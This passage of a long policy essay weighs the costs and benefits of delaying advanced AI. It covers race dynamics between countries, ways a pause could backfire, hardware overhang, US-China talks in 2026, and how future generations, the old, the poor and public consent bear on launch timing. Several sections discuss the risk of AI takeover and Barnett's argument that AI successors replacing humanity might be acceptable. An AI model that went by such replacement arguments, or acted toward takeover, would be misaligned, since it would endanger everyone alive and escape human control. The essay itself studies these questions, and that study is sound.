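| --- | --- | --- |
| A country afraid of coming second | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| A country with no rival | 6.25 | 26.25 |
| A single planner acting for both countries | 11.25 | 51.25 |

If the loss from a catastrophe is 20 and the value of AI is between 1.25 and 6.25, each country will race to launch even though it expects to lose by doing so. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". A worse catastrophe widens the range, because it would deter a country without a rival but not one afraid of coming second.

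The race gets worse if each country distrusts the other's safety work. Suppose each thinks that its own launch would succeed 80 percent of the time and its rival's only 70 percent. They cannot both be right, but each believes that going first would lower the risk of catastrophe by ten percentage points. If a catastrophe would do 20 units of harm, each expects going first to prevent 2 units on average. That is more than the launch costs, so a country would launch even if AI were of no other use to it. If a catastrophe would do 100 units of harm, the expected benefit rises to 10. The countries that worry most about a careless rival therefore race hardest.

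Tan's result depends on the assumption that if one country holds back, the other launches immediately, so holding back makes nobody safer. Suppose instead that the rival will not be ready for a year, and that safety work during that year will raise the chance of success from 80 to 82 percent. A country would then launch now only if AI were worth more than 1.75, or more than 3.75 if a catastrophe means a loss of 100. The size of the catastrophe now affects the decision again, but both thresholds are still far below what a single planner would require. Fudenberg and Koh also found, in a model where firms can slow down at any time, that a large enough danger can make restraint stable.

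Tan agrees that a country can be careful if it confirms that its rival is far from launching. Near the end of the race, the same information could be dangerous, because a country that sees it is about to lose may launch an unsafe system in self-defence. He would therefore combine monitoring with a promise to share the benefits. With the numbers above, guaranteeing the second country 44 percent of AI's value would make both countries as cautious as the single planner, if a catastrophe means a loss of 20. The promise would have to be credible, and a country that had just gained overwhelming power might not keep it.

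### How a pause could backfire

Bostrom lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. Even without leading to a pause, a campaign might intensify competition between countries by drawing attention to AI's strategic importance, turn some activists violent, or lead AI companies to band together and play down the risk. If nobody paused and no disaster followed, people might ignore later warnings. They might also refuse to pause again if the first pause came too early and seemed pointless.

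Other items on the list concern pauses that governments design badly or cannot enforce. Regulators might demand paperwork that slows useful products without making dangerous ones safer. Development might continue in secret or in less cooperative countries, and parties to a treaty might cheat or accuse each other of cheating. The pause could cause a recession that makes people more hostile to each other, lead governments to build an oppressive system of control, or become permanent. The pause would also leave people exposed for longer to dangers that more advanced AI could have reduced.

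Bostrom doesn't say how likely any of these outcomes is, and they cannot all happen together. For example, a pause too weak to stop development elsewhere is unlikely to become a permanent worldwide ban. He also says a failed campaign could still help, for instance by attracting money to safety research. Even some people who want the United States to prepare for slowing down write in Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that they "aren't certain whether the benefits of pacing outweigh the downsides". They worry particularly that the government would carry out the policy badly.

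If a delay exempted national security work, AI development could move from companies to armed forces. Bostrom expects this to bring more destructive uses, less public oversight and perhaps less competent safety work. But armed forces also depend on civilian progress, so slowing companies would slow some military work too. Anthropic reports, for example, that China's military already uses DeepSeek's models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. To guard against secret programmes, the AI Futures Project recommends acting early to prevent countries from building up computing power that inspectors do not know about.

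A pause might also lead to war, for instance if one country accused another of cheating and attacked its data centres. An upcoming launch could provoke a war too, because a country that expects its rival to gain permanent dominance has the strongest reason to attack just before the launch. A delay gives diplomats another year to prevent that.

Governments could become more repressive during the year. Anthropic argues that dictators have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and that powerful AI may remove this need. A dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow would be an existential catastrophe, so launching advanced AI could end in catastrophe even if the AI did exactly what its owners wanted. A pause on stronger models would not stop governments from using existing AI to censor and monitor people, but it would also deny dictators the stronger models.

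Enforcing a pause can also concentrate power. The AI Futures Project points out that a limit on how companies use their computing power applies to all of them equally. If officials instead judge how dangerous each company is, they could use those judgements to punish a company they dislike. One reader of the project's *AI 2040* thought the American government would be more likely to take over the companies than to leave superintelligence in private hands. Launch risk would then depend heavily on how careful one government was.

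How much power a pause requires depends on who carries it out. Bostrom compares three cases:

| Who pauses | What ends the pause | Main political dangers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The leading developer | A competitor catches up | The lead may last only a few months |
| One government | The government lifts it | Bureaucracy, militarisation, or a leader who uses AI to seize power |
| Several governments, by treaty | They agree to end it, or the treaty breaks down | Cheating, a permanent ban, or an oppressive system of enforcement |

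He finds the first kind relatively attractive because it needs no new authority and ends on its own. The AI Futures Project thinks the United States could gain at most about a year by acting alone, whereas an international agreement could gain years or even decades. A one-year delay might therefore not need the worldwide enforcement that makes a longer one politically dangerous.

According to the hardware overhang argument, AI might advance abruptly after a pause because chips and algorithms would keep improving during it. In Gan's scenario, computing power quadruples in a year, which doubles the speed of research. If a lab paused for a year and then went back to spending half its compute on capabilities, the takeoff would take about 11 months instead of 18. The year's pause would therefore postpone the end of the takeoff by only about five months, and people would have less time to respond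 at each stage. A lab could avoid this by using a smaller share of its compute after the pause, but it would have little reason to do so with a rival close behind. The AI Futures Project calls unused chips "dry tinder" and has suggested that countries be able to destroy each other's computing power if an agreement collapses. The effect would be smaller if investors bought fewer chips during the pause, a possibility Gan's scenario leaves out.

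### What governments could do with the year

The political setting could also be much better a year later. MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that advanced AI could fit a century of technological progress into a decade, while politicians and officials would still think and meet at ordinary human speed. If the twentieth century had passed ten times as fast, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that with only 24 hours to decide, he and his colleagues would probably have chosen a much riskier course.

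MacAskill and Moorhouse think people have to prepare some solutions, including reforms of slow institutions and agreements to share power, before this acceleration begins. Countries may agree to share power more easily while none of them knows who will win. An extra year is therefore valuable, but only if governments use it to prepare. A later launch would not slow the acceleration once it started.

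Engineers also need time to develop technology for checking whether countries are keeping an agreement. IFP proposes a consortium of government and industry to build and test it. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors inside American companies could enforce domestic rules with little preparation, but an international agreement would need tools that work even if a government tries to defeat them, such as devices that monitor the network traffic in a data centre. If these tools became available during the year, each country would have less reason to fear that the other was secretly racing ahead.

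Public and political support could also grow. In 2026 more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow AI. But the reader of *AI 2040* doubted that politicians would soon accept the AI safety community's view of the problem, because superintelligence still sounds absurd to most of them. Another year of more capable AI or a serious accident might persuade them, though Tan expects an accident to change little because each country would still want to win.

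Political change could reduce risk far more than a year of safety research. Greenblatt puts the risk of AI takeover at 75 percent in the worst of his scenarios and 7 percent in the best. If a year's delay gave the world even a one-in-twenty chance of moving from the worst to the best, it would lower the risk by 3.4 percentage points. These risk figures are one researcher's guesses, and a year could also make cooperation less likely.

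### The talks and chip rules of 2026

US-China relations in 2026 offer evidence for both views. In May the two governments agreed in Beijing to hold new talks on AI safety. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials valued these talks partly for what they could reveal about China's progress and weaknesses. In September China's commerce ministry said the first dialogue had taken place as part of trade negotiations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). That week, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two countries agreed to meet again in November and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

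Xi and President Donald Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November for their third summit of the year and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported.

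None of the reported agreements limits how fast either country develops AI or lets one inspect the other's data centres. In Shenzhen, Xi called for coordination on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi's call makes it harder to assume that China would refuse any agreement, although it may not show what Chinese developers would do, and the country that is behind has more to gain from a slowdown.

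BigGo Finance also reported that the United States tightened its restrictions on exporting advanced AI chips to China just before the Shenzhen summit. Executives at top Chinese labs were already worried that a shortage of computing power would leave China further behind, according to Anthropic's May paper.

If the tighter chip controls work, China will take longer to catch up, and American developers will be able to pause briefly with less risk of losing the lead. But they could also make a long international pause harder to arrange, because China may be less willing to join if it thinks the United States is using the controls to hold it back.

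### Signs that politics is getting better or worse

No source measures how much politics changes launch risk in a year, and the events of 2026 do not show whether the risk rises or falls as a result. One useful sign is how long Chinese companies take to match each new American model. If that time shrank quickly during a slowdown, waiting would be getting more dangerous, unless Chinese developers were also becoming more careful. Better protection against theft would suggest that waiting was getting less dangerous.

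Inspections would be much stronger evidence of cooperation than another joint statement. It would also be encouraging if either government used the new incident channel to report an accident that embarrassed it, or if companies in both countries followed OpenAI's example by holding back models that failed safety tests. More secret military projects or a breakdown of the talks would suggest that the political setting was getting worse.

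A government could begin with a three-month pause and extend it only if these signs were good, so it would not have to predict all this a year in advance. If the AI Futures Project's estimates are right and China caught up at a steady pace, the United States would still have about three quarters of its lead when it decided whether to extend the pause.

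## Whose interests count: future people, the old and the young, and consent

In 2026 Bostrom looked for the launch date that would be best for people alive today, but in 2003 he had made one of the best-known arguments for putting future people first. His essay *Astronomical Waste* begins with an apparent case for haste. Humanity could one day settle other star systems, and until it does, the energy of those stars goes to waste. Even if each star supported only ten billion biological humans, the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, could hold about 10²³ people at a time. If each lived for a century, a year's delay would forfeit about 10²¹ lives.

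Bostrom nevertheless argued that someone who wants as much total welfare as possible should care more about safety than speed, because extinction would forfeit all of these lives and a delay only a tiny share of them. If settled galaxies stay habitable for a billion years, a year's delay loses a billionth of the future, while lowering extinction risk by one percentage point saves a hundredth of it. That one point offsets ten million years of delay, and more if galaxies last longer, as they should. Bostrom used "astronomical waste" to mean what delay would lose, but many later writers use it to mean what extinction would lose, as EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* points out.

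If the background risk of extinction is 0.1 percent a year, humanity has almost no chance of surviving even ten thousand years, let alone ten million. Every ten years of waiting adds about one percentage point of extinction risk from other causes, so cutting the risk from launching advanced AI by one point justifies only about ten years of delay. This background risk limits the wait, while the loss from settling other galaxies later hardly affects it.

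Binder's rule, which is based only on humanity's survival, therefore also works for someone who counts future people. With safety progress of 10 percent a year, its break-even launch risk is about 1 percent, compared with about 19 percent in Bostrom's model for people alive today. Binder's figure is lower because humanity is much less likely to go extinct during a year's wait than a person is to die. Even so, Binder writes in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* that he was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

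### Giving future people some weight

The 2026 paper leaves the impersonal analysis for later, and Bostrom admits that it "might never get done". He told readers that he would not endorse the person-affecting view, all things considered, but he thinks it may be part of a more plausible view, or deserve seats in a "moral parliament", where imaginary delegates for different moral views bargain over what to do.

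One can estimate what such a compromise would recommend. Suppose that after a successful launch, all future people together matter *F* times as much as everyone alive today. With *m*₀ and *m*₁ as people's yearly risk of dying before and after the launch, adding up what both groups gain and lose by waiting gives

*p*\* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁ + *F* × *d*) / (*m*₀ + *r* + *F* × (*d* + *r*)).

The table uses safety progress of 10 percent and a background hazard of 0.1 percent. The last column uses the actual death rate, about 0.75 percent a year, instead of Bostrom's.

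| Weight of all future people compared with everyone alive today | Break-even risk at Bostrom's death rate | Break-even risk at the actual death rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 19% | 6% |
| Equal | 11% | 4% |
| Ten times as much | 3% | 1.4% |
| Overwhelming | 0.9% | 0.9% |

Someone can reject Bostrom's astronomical numbers and still be very cautious. If all future generations together matter only ten times as much as the present one, the break-even risk is already close to what it would be if they mattered a trillion times as much.

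A reader of Bostrom's paper tried a different compromise. He supposed that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a launch risk of 20 percent and safety progress of 10 percent a year, the best wait grew from 8 months to 11 years. If people would give up half, the best wait was at least 28 years in every case Bostrom considered. These results use the death rate Bostrom assumed. At the actual rate, people alive today would lose little or nothing by waiting 11 years, because that is close to the best wait for them anyway.

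### Whether AI would leave the future empty

Barnett thinks the argument of Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* applies to asteroids but not to AI. An asteroid that killed everyone might end complex life on Earth for good, whereas an AI that did so would still exist and could build a civilisation and settle the galaxies itself. If the members of that civilisation had lives worth living, much of the future Bostrom cared about would survive. Barnett agrees that this would be an absolute disaster for the eight billion people who died, but he calls it a catastrophe of replacement. He points out that every generation dies and leaves the world to others, and he suspects that people who find replacement by AI vastly worse are favouring their own species.

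How far this weakens the case for delay depends on how good the AI's future would be. Let *v* be its value as a fraction of the value of a future in which the launch goes well. A takeover then loses only 1 − *v* of the future, whereas a pandemic that killed everyone during the wait would lose all of it. For someone who cares only about the long-term future, the break-even launch risk becomes

*p*\* = *d* / ((*d* + *r*) × (1 − *v*)).

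With the same inputs as before, this is 0.9 percent if the AI's future is worthless, 1.9 percent if it is half as good as the human one, and about 9 percent if it is nine tenths as good. If the two are equally good, no launch risk is too high, because waiting only adds the risk that some other danger prevents both futures. Barnett would not go that far, since he also cares about the people a takeover would kill.

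His argument therefore holds only if AI successors are, on average, nearly as valuable as human ones. Barnett answers that nobody has good evidence either way. An AI civilisation could turn out much worse than a human one or much better, and he sees no reason apart from species bias to assume it would be worse.

Critics reply that the uncertainty isn't symmetrical, because parents and children share genes and a culture and so care about much the same things. They see no comparable reason to expect this of an AI that has killed everyone. One critic adds that people have obligations to the next generation and no right to trade away its future. Barnett responds that AIs will learn from human data, and that people alive today already disagree about what matters.

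AIs might also have no experiences at all. Bostrom described such a world as "a Disneyland without children", full of technical marvels with nobody to enjoy them. Barnett thinks this worry rests on a confusion, because he sees no reason why only biological brains could produce anything of moral value. But he would have to be very confident of that. If there is an even chance that AI successors would feel nothing, and they would otherwise be as valuable as humans, *v* is one half and the break-even risk is still below 2 percent. The average would return to one only if there were also a good chance that AIs would be much *more* valuable than humans.

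Barnett also asks people to choose between two futures. In one, everyone alive enjoys another hundred years in a utopia and then dies painlessly, and sentient aliens inherit the world. In the other, everyone suffers for two years and dies in pain, and new humans take their place. He suspects most people would choose the first, and he is probably right. But people alive today fare far better in the first future, so that choice would show only that people don't value the survival of the species above everything else. A better test would keep the happy century the same in both futures and change only whether humans or aliens come next.

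Barnett also objects that, even if humans would make better use of the future, delay might only postpone an inevitable transition to a world run by AI. The effects of the delay would then become negligible over millions of years. This would be a strong objection to a delay in which nobody did any safety work. But successful safety work would change what the AI does once it has power, and that difference could last.

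### When faster progress has lasting value

*Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* (Ord, 2023) offers a way to separate lasting effects from temporary ones. Ord draws humanity's future as a curve that shows how well things are going at each moment. The area under the curve is the value of the whole future. Speeding up all progress by a year moves the curve a year to the left.

Ord (2024) shows in *On the value of advancing progress* that whether faster progress adds to the total value of humanity's history depends on what brings that history to an end. Suppose a year at today's quality of life is worth 1 and a year at the end of humanity's history is worth 10. If humanity will end on a fixed date, perhaps because of some natural event, advancing progress by a year skips a year worth 1 and adds one worth 10, for a gain of 9. But if humanity will end when it invents something that destroys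 it, the end also comes a year sooner, so people lose a year worth 1 and gain nothing.

Slowing everything down by a year would reverse these effects, losing 9 in the first case and gaining 1 in the second. Ord thinks nobody knows enough about the link between progress and extinction to say which case is closer to the truth. He thinks this uncertainty undermines the usual argument for advancing progress. He suggests either studying that link or favouring some kinds of progress over others, to change humanity's direction as well as its speed.

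Delaying the launch of advanced AI by a year while safety research continues is an attempt to lower the risk of losing the future. Even if the delay loses 9 units of value, it needs to lower that risk very little to be worthwhile. If the future holds a billion years worth 10 units each, its total value is ten billion units, so lowering the risk of losing it by one in a billion is worth 10 units.

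*Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* also considers the chance that humanity's values become locked in at some point. If so, better values now could guide people for millions of years. This is one answer to Barnett's worry that the effects of delay would fade over time. The lock-in could happen at launch, because whoever controls a superintelligence, or the superintelligence itself, might be able to prevent any later change. A year's delay could then have permanent effects, good if people used it to improve those values and bad if it let a dictator catch up.

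### The old, the sick and the poor

Even people who care only about their own lives would choose very different launch dates, because their risk of dying during the wait differs with age. The next table applies Bostrom's formula to people of different ages. It assumes a launch risk of 20 percent, safety progress of 10 percent a year, and a yearly risk of dying that is 0.1 percent at age 30 and doubles every eight years. It also assumes, as his model does, that a successful launch gives everyone 1,400 more years of life on average.

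| Age today | Chance of dying this year | Best wait | Launch risk by then |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 0.1% | 17 years | 3% |
| 50 | 0.6% | 8 years | 9% |
| 60 | 1.3% | 3 years | 14% |
| 70 | 3.2% | None | 20% |

A healthy 30-year-old has little to lose by waiting for a safer launch, while a 70-year-old might not live to see it. Serious illness has the same effect as age. If a patient has an even chance of surviving the year and launch risk is 80 percent, an immediate launch gives her a 20 percent chance of a very long life. Waiting a year lowers the risk to 72 percent, but her chance falls to 14 percent because she may die first.

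If treatments arrived ten years after the launch, everyone would have more reason to hurry, because the risk of waiting would depend on how likely people are to die around the time the treatments appear, when they would be ten years older. The 30-year-old's best wait would fall from 17 years to about 12.

Bostrom thinks people whose lives are hard can also reasonably accept more risk, because they have less to lose and more to gain. In one of his examples, the choice is to launch now or never, and a launch, if successful, raises average remaining life from 40 years to only 60. The highest risk worth taking is then 33 percent for someone whose quality of life would stay the same, 67 percent if their life would become twice as good, and 93 percent if it would become ten times as good.

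Poor people also tend to die sooner. Life expectancy at birth differs by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries. The gap in remaining years of life is smaller because poor countries have younger populations, but Bostrom says it does not disappear.

The poor gain from an early launch only if they receive what it makes possible. One reader objected that Bostrom's model gives everyone a longer life, whereas the rich might keep the treatments for themselves. If only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires lived for 1,400 years, average remaining life across the world's population would rise by less than five hours. Few medical treatments have stayed that exclusive, but if these took even a decade or two to reach poor countries, they would come too late for many of the people whose hardship is offered as a reason to launch early.

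### Priority to the worse off

Many philosophers think a benefit matters more if it goes to someone who is badly off. This view, called prioritarianism, usually favours an earlier launch, because the people who would gain most from it are often old, sick or poor.

Suppose 12 percent of people are frail and have a 5.5 percent chance of dying this year, while everyone else has a 0.1 percent chance, which gives roughly the actual average death rate. With safety progress of 10 percent a year, the break-even launch risk is 6 percent if everyone counts equally. If the frail count double, it rises to 10 percent.

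However, an 80-year-old has less time left than a 20-year-old but has already had four times as much life, so it isn't obvious that she is worse off. Bostrom rejects the idea that having lived longer weakens a person's claim. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old with a genetic condition that will kill them both at 30, and a single dose of a drug that would let one of them live to 50. The 10-year-old does not seem to have a stronger claim to the drug just because he has lived for less time.

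He finds it more plausible to compare people's total lifespans. In rich countries, people around 80 may be worst off on this measure, since children can expect to benefit from decades of medical progress and anyone already 100 has lived longer than most. Far more people are well below 80 than well above it, so this measure still gives the young somewhat less weight and favours an earlier launch. In poor countries the result is unclear, because so many children die early.

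The opposite conclusion follows from what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, that dying before about seventy is bad but living much longer adds little. A launch then offers the young almost nothing except a better quality of life, and it could kill them before seventy. Suppose a 30-year-old can expect to live 37 of the 40 years before she turns 70, and a successful launch would raise this to about 39.5. If only those years count, she should refuse a launch with more than about a 6 percent chance of killing her, even if the only alternative is never to launch. In Bostrom's simplest model, which has no limit of seventy, a risk of up to 97 percent is acceptable.

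Bostrom replies that people see little value in great age because it now brings illness, loneliness and the loss of friends. He sees no reason why life should stop being valuable after seventy years if everyone stayed healthy. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

The study is good evidence that very old people value staying alive, which counts against the full cup view. But it also makes it harder to accept Bostrom's assumption that life would be twice as good after a launch, at least if the improvement comes from better health. Someone who thought a year in excellent health was worth two in her present condition would give up as many as six months of a year, rather than one month, to spend the rest of it in excellent health.

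Concern for relatives blurs the conflict between age groups. A grandmother might prefer a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, and a young man might prefer an earlier one for his father's. Bostrom expects these effects to roughly cancel out.

### Consent and what people actually want

Haggstrom objects that nobody has asked the people whose lives are at stake. He thinks developers should have the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence, which he calls "the most momentous action ever in the history of humanity". He doesn't demand that everyone agree, since that would amount to a ban. Bostrom's paper does not mention consent, an omission Haggstrom calls shockingly elitist.

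A reader made a similar complaint about the comparison with surgery, in which a patient normally decides for herself whether to have the operation. Bostrom replied that analysing the risks can help people choose, whoever ought to make the decision. He expects the outcome to depend on processes that are "not morally optimal or maximally legitimate", so he is more interested in how various people might nudge them. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but the comparison is still flawed because someone who objects to a launch cannot opt out the way a patient can refuse surgery.

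A vote might also produce a much later date than Bostrom's model does. The median age of the world's population is a little over 30, so if everyone voted in their own interest, using the assumptions behind the table of ages, about half would want to wait 17 years or more. The wait would be somewhat shorter if only adults voted. In his model, which gives everyone the same average death rate, the optimal wait is 8 months.

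Majority rule would not be fair to everyone, because the young could outvote the old and choose to wait, depriving older people of their last chance of a longer life. But after a vote to wait, the survivors could still change their minds, which they could not do after a failed launch. This is a reason to require stronger consent for launching than for waiting.

Haggstrom's other complaint is that Bostrom counts people's well-being instead of what they want. Haggstrom cares about future generations, and a model restricted to the lifespans of existing people leaves this wish out. Launching advanced AI anyway, on the grounds that people are confused about their real interests, would be paternalism. He says he doesn't oppose all paternalism, but he rejects offering people radical life extension at a 95 percent risk of killing everyone.

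Bostrom accepts that people want things the model leaves out, such as for the world not to end. He says this wish belongs in the analysis of existential risk that he set aside. Leaving it out matters a good deal, because someone who cares only about existing people could still give weight to humanity's survival on the grounds that so many of them want it.

People disagree about how much governments care about future generations. One reader argued that politicians already plan for people who are not yet born, for instance by requiring nuclear waste to stay sealed for hundreds of years. He added that almost any politician would be horrified if everyone became infertile, even if all those alive led happy lives. Bostrom answered that governments spend far more on amenities for current citizens than on such projects, and that they often leave future generations with large debts. Both can be right,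 because governments may do little for distant generations and still regard the end of humanity as a disaster.

Another reader cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues, who asked people to compare human extinction with a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of humanity. Most did not judge extinction uniquely bad, but more did when the researchers asked them to consider the long-term consequences. A quick poll might therefore understate how much people would care about the future after thinking about it.

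### Gambling with everyone

Several readers thought Bostrom's premise was wrong. One argued that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have bet everything on very slim chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. He compared the premise to the outlook of a sociopath who doesn't mind killing people to get what he wants.

The comparison is unfair to people who hold person-affecting views. As another reader pointed out, some of them have devoted their careers to helping others, and they doubt that creating new happy people is altruistic while existing people suffer. Bostrom defended himself by saying that philosophers often work out what follows from a position without endorsing it, and that his earlier papers did the same for the impersonal view.

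The example of earlier generations is harder to answer. Suppose people in 1900 could have accepted a 50 percent chance of extinction in return for very long lives. They would have gained years of life on average, so the gamble would have been worth taking under Bostrom's simplest model. People born later would have had no say, and on the person-affecting view, people who never come to exist lose nothing. Anyone who is glad, and not only for selfish reasons, that the people of 1900 had no such option probably gives some weight to people who do not exist yet.

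The reader who compared a 97 percent launch risk with the certain death of 97 percent of people made the same objection to lower risks. In Bostrom's model, a 20 percent chance that everyone dies is equivalent to killing 1.6 billion people so that the rest can live longer, which would plainly be horrible. The gamble is even worse for anyone who cares about future generations, since it might leave no survivors to have descendants.

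Bostrom replied that killing a random group of people may differ morally from allowing technology to progress, even if the consequences are equally bad. He also noted that the certain deaths would create extreme inequality between those who died and those who lived for centuries, which matters to some egalitarians.

His first reply explains much of the horror. A government that permits driving can predict roughly how many people will die on the roads, and hardly anyone calls this mass murder. To set aside the question of killing, suppose there are two natural viruses. The first is certain to kill a fifth of humanity, and the second has a 20 percent chance of killing everyone. The expected number of deaths is the same, and so is each person's risk. Someone who would much rather face the first virus has a reason to be more cautious about AI than Bostrom's model implies.

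Other readers said that a launch could lead to something worse than death, with a few people gaining complete control over everyone else and treating them cruelly for centuries. The chance of this would have to be substantial to change the model's results much. If one in ten failed launches left people with lives as bad as the hoped-for lives would be good, and the rest killed everyone, the break-even risk at the actual death rate would fall from 6 to about 5.5 percent. If half of failed launches led to such lives, it would fall to about 4 percent.

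Cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that later medicine can revive them, may also make delay less harmful to those who would die during it. Several readers raised this possibility. Bostrom thinks there is a decent chance that existing methods preserve people well enough, and he agrees that progress in cryonics would justify a longer wait. If half of those who died during the delay could later be revived, the break-even risk for people alive today would fall from 6 to about 3 percent. But almost nobody signs up for cryonics, and nobody has revived a person preserved this way.

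### How much risk the public would accept

If consent matters, the most useful evidence would be how much risk people would accept for a given benefit. Surveys about the probability of a catastrophe don't measure this. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before a Harvard event, the audience put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or severe disempowerment at about 50 percent on average. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers answered a similar question with a median of 5 percent and an average of 16 percent. The Harvard audience had chosen to attend an event about the danger, so their answers are weak evidence of what the general public thinks.

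The gap still poses a problem for informed consent. Someone who would accept a launch risk of 10 percent should vote for a launch if she believes the researchers' median estimate and against it if she believes the Harvard audience's. A yes-or-no vote would therefore not separate how dangerous people think a launch is from how much danger they would accept.

A better survey would give respondents specific figures to assume. It could describe a launch with a 1 percent risk of killing everyone to some respondents and one with a 10 percent risk to others, along with how much another year's work would lower that risk and how many people would die in the meantime. Respondents should also give their ages, since Bostrom's model predicts that people in their seventies would accept far more risk than people in their thirties. If older respondents were just as cautious as younger ones, that would suggest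 they cared about more than their own remaining years.
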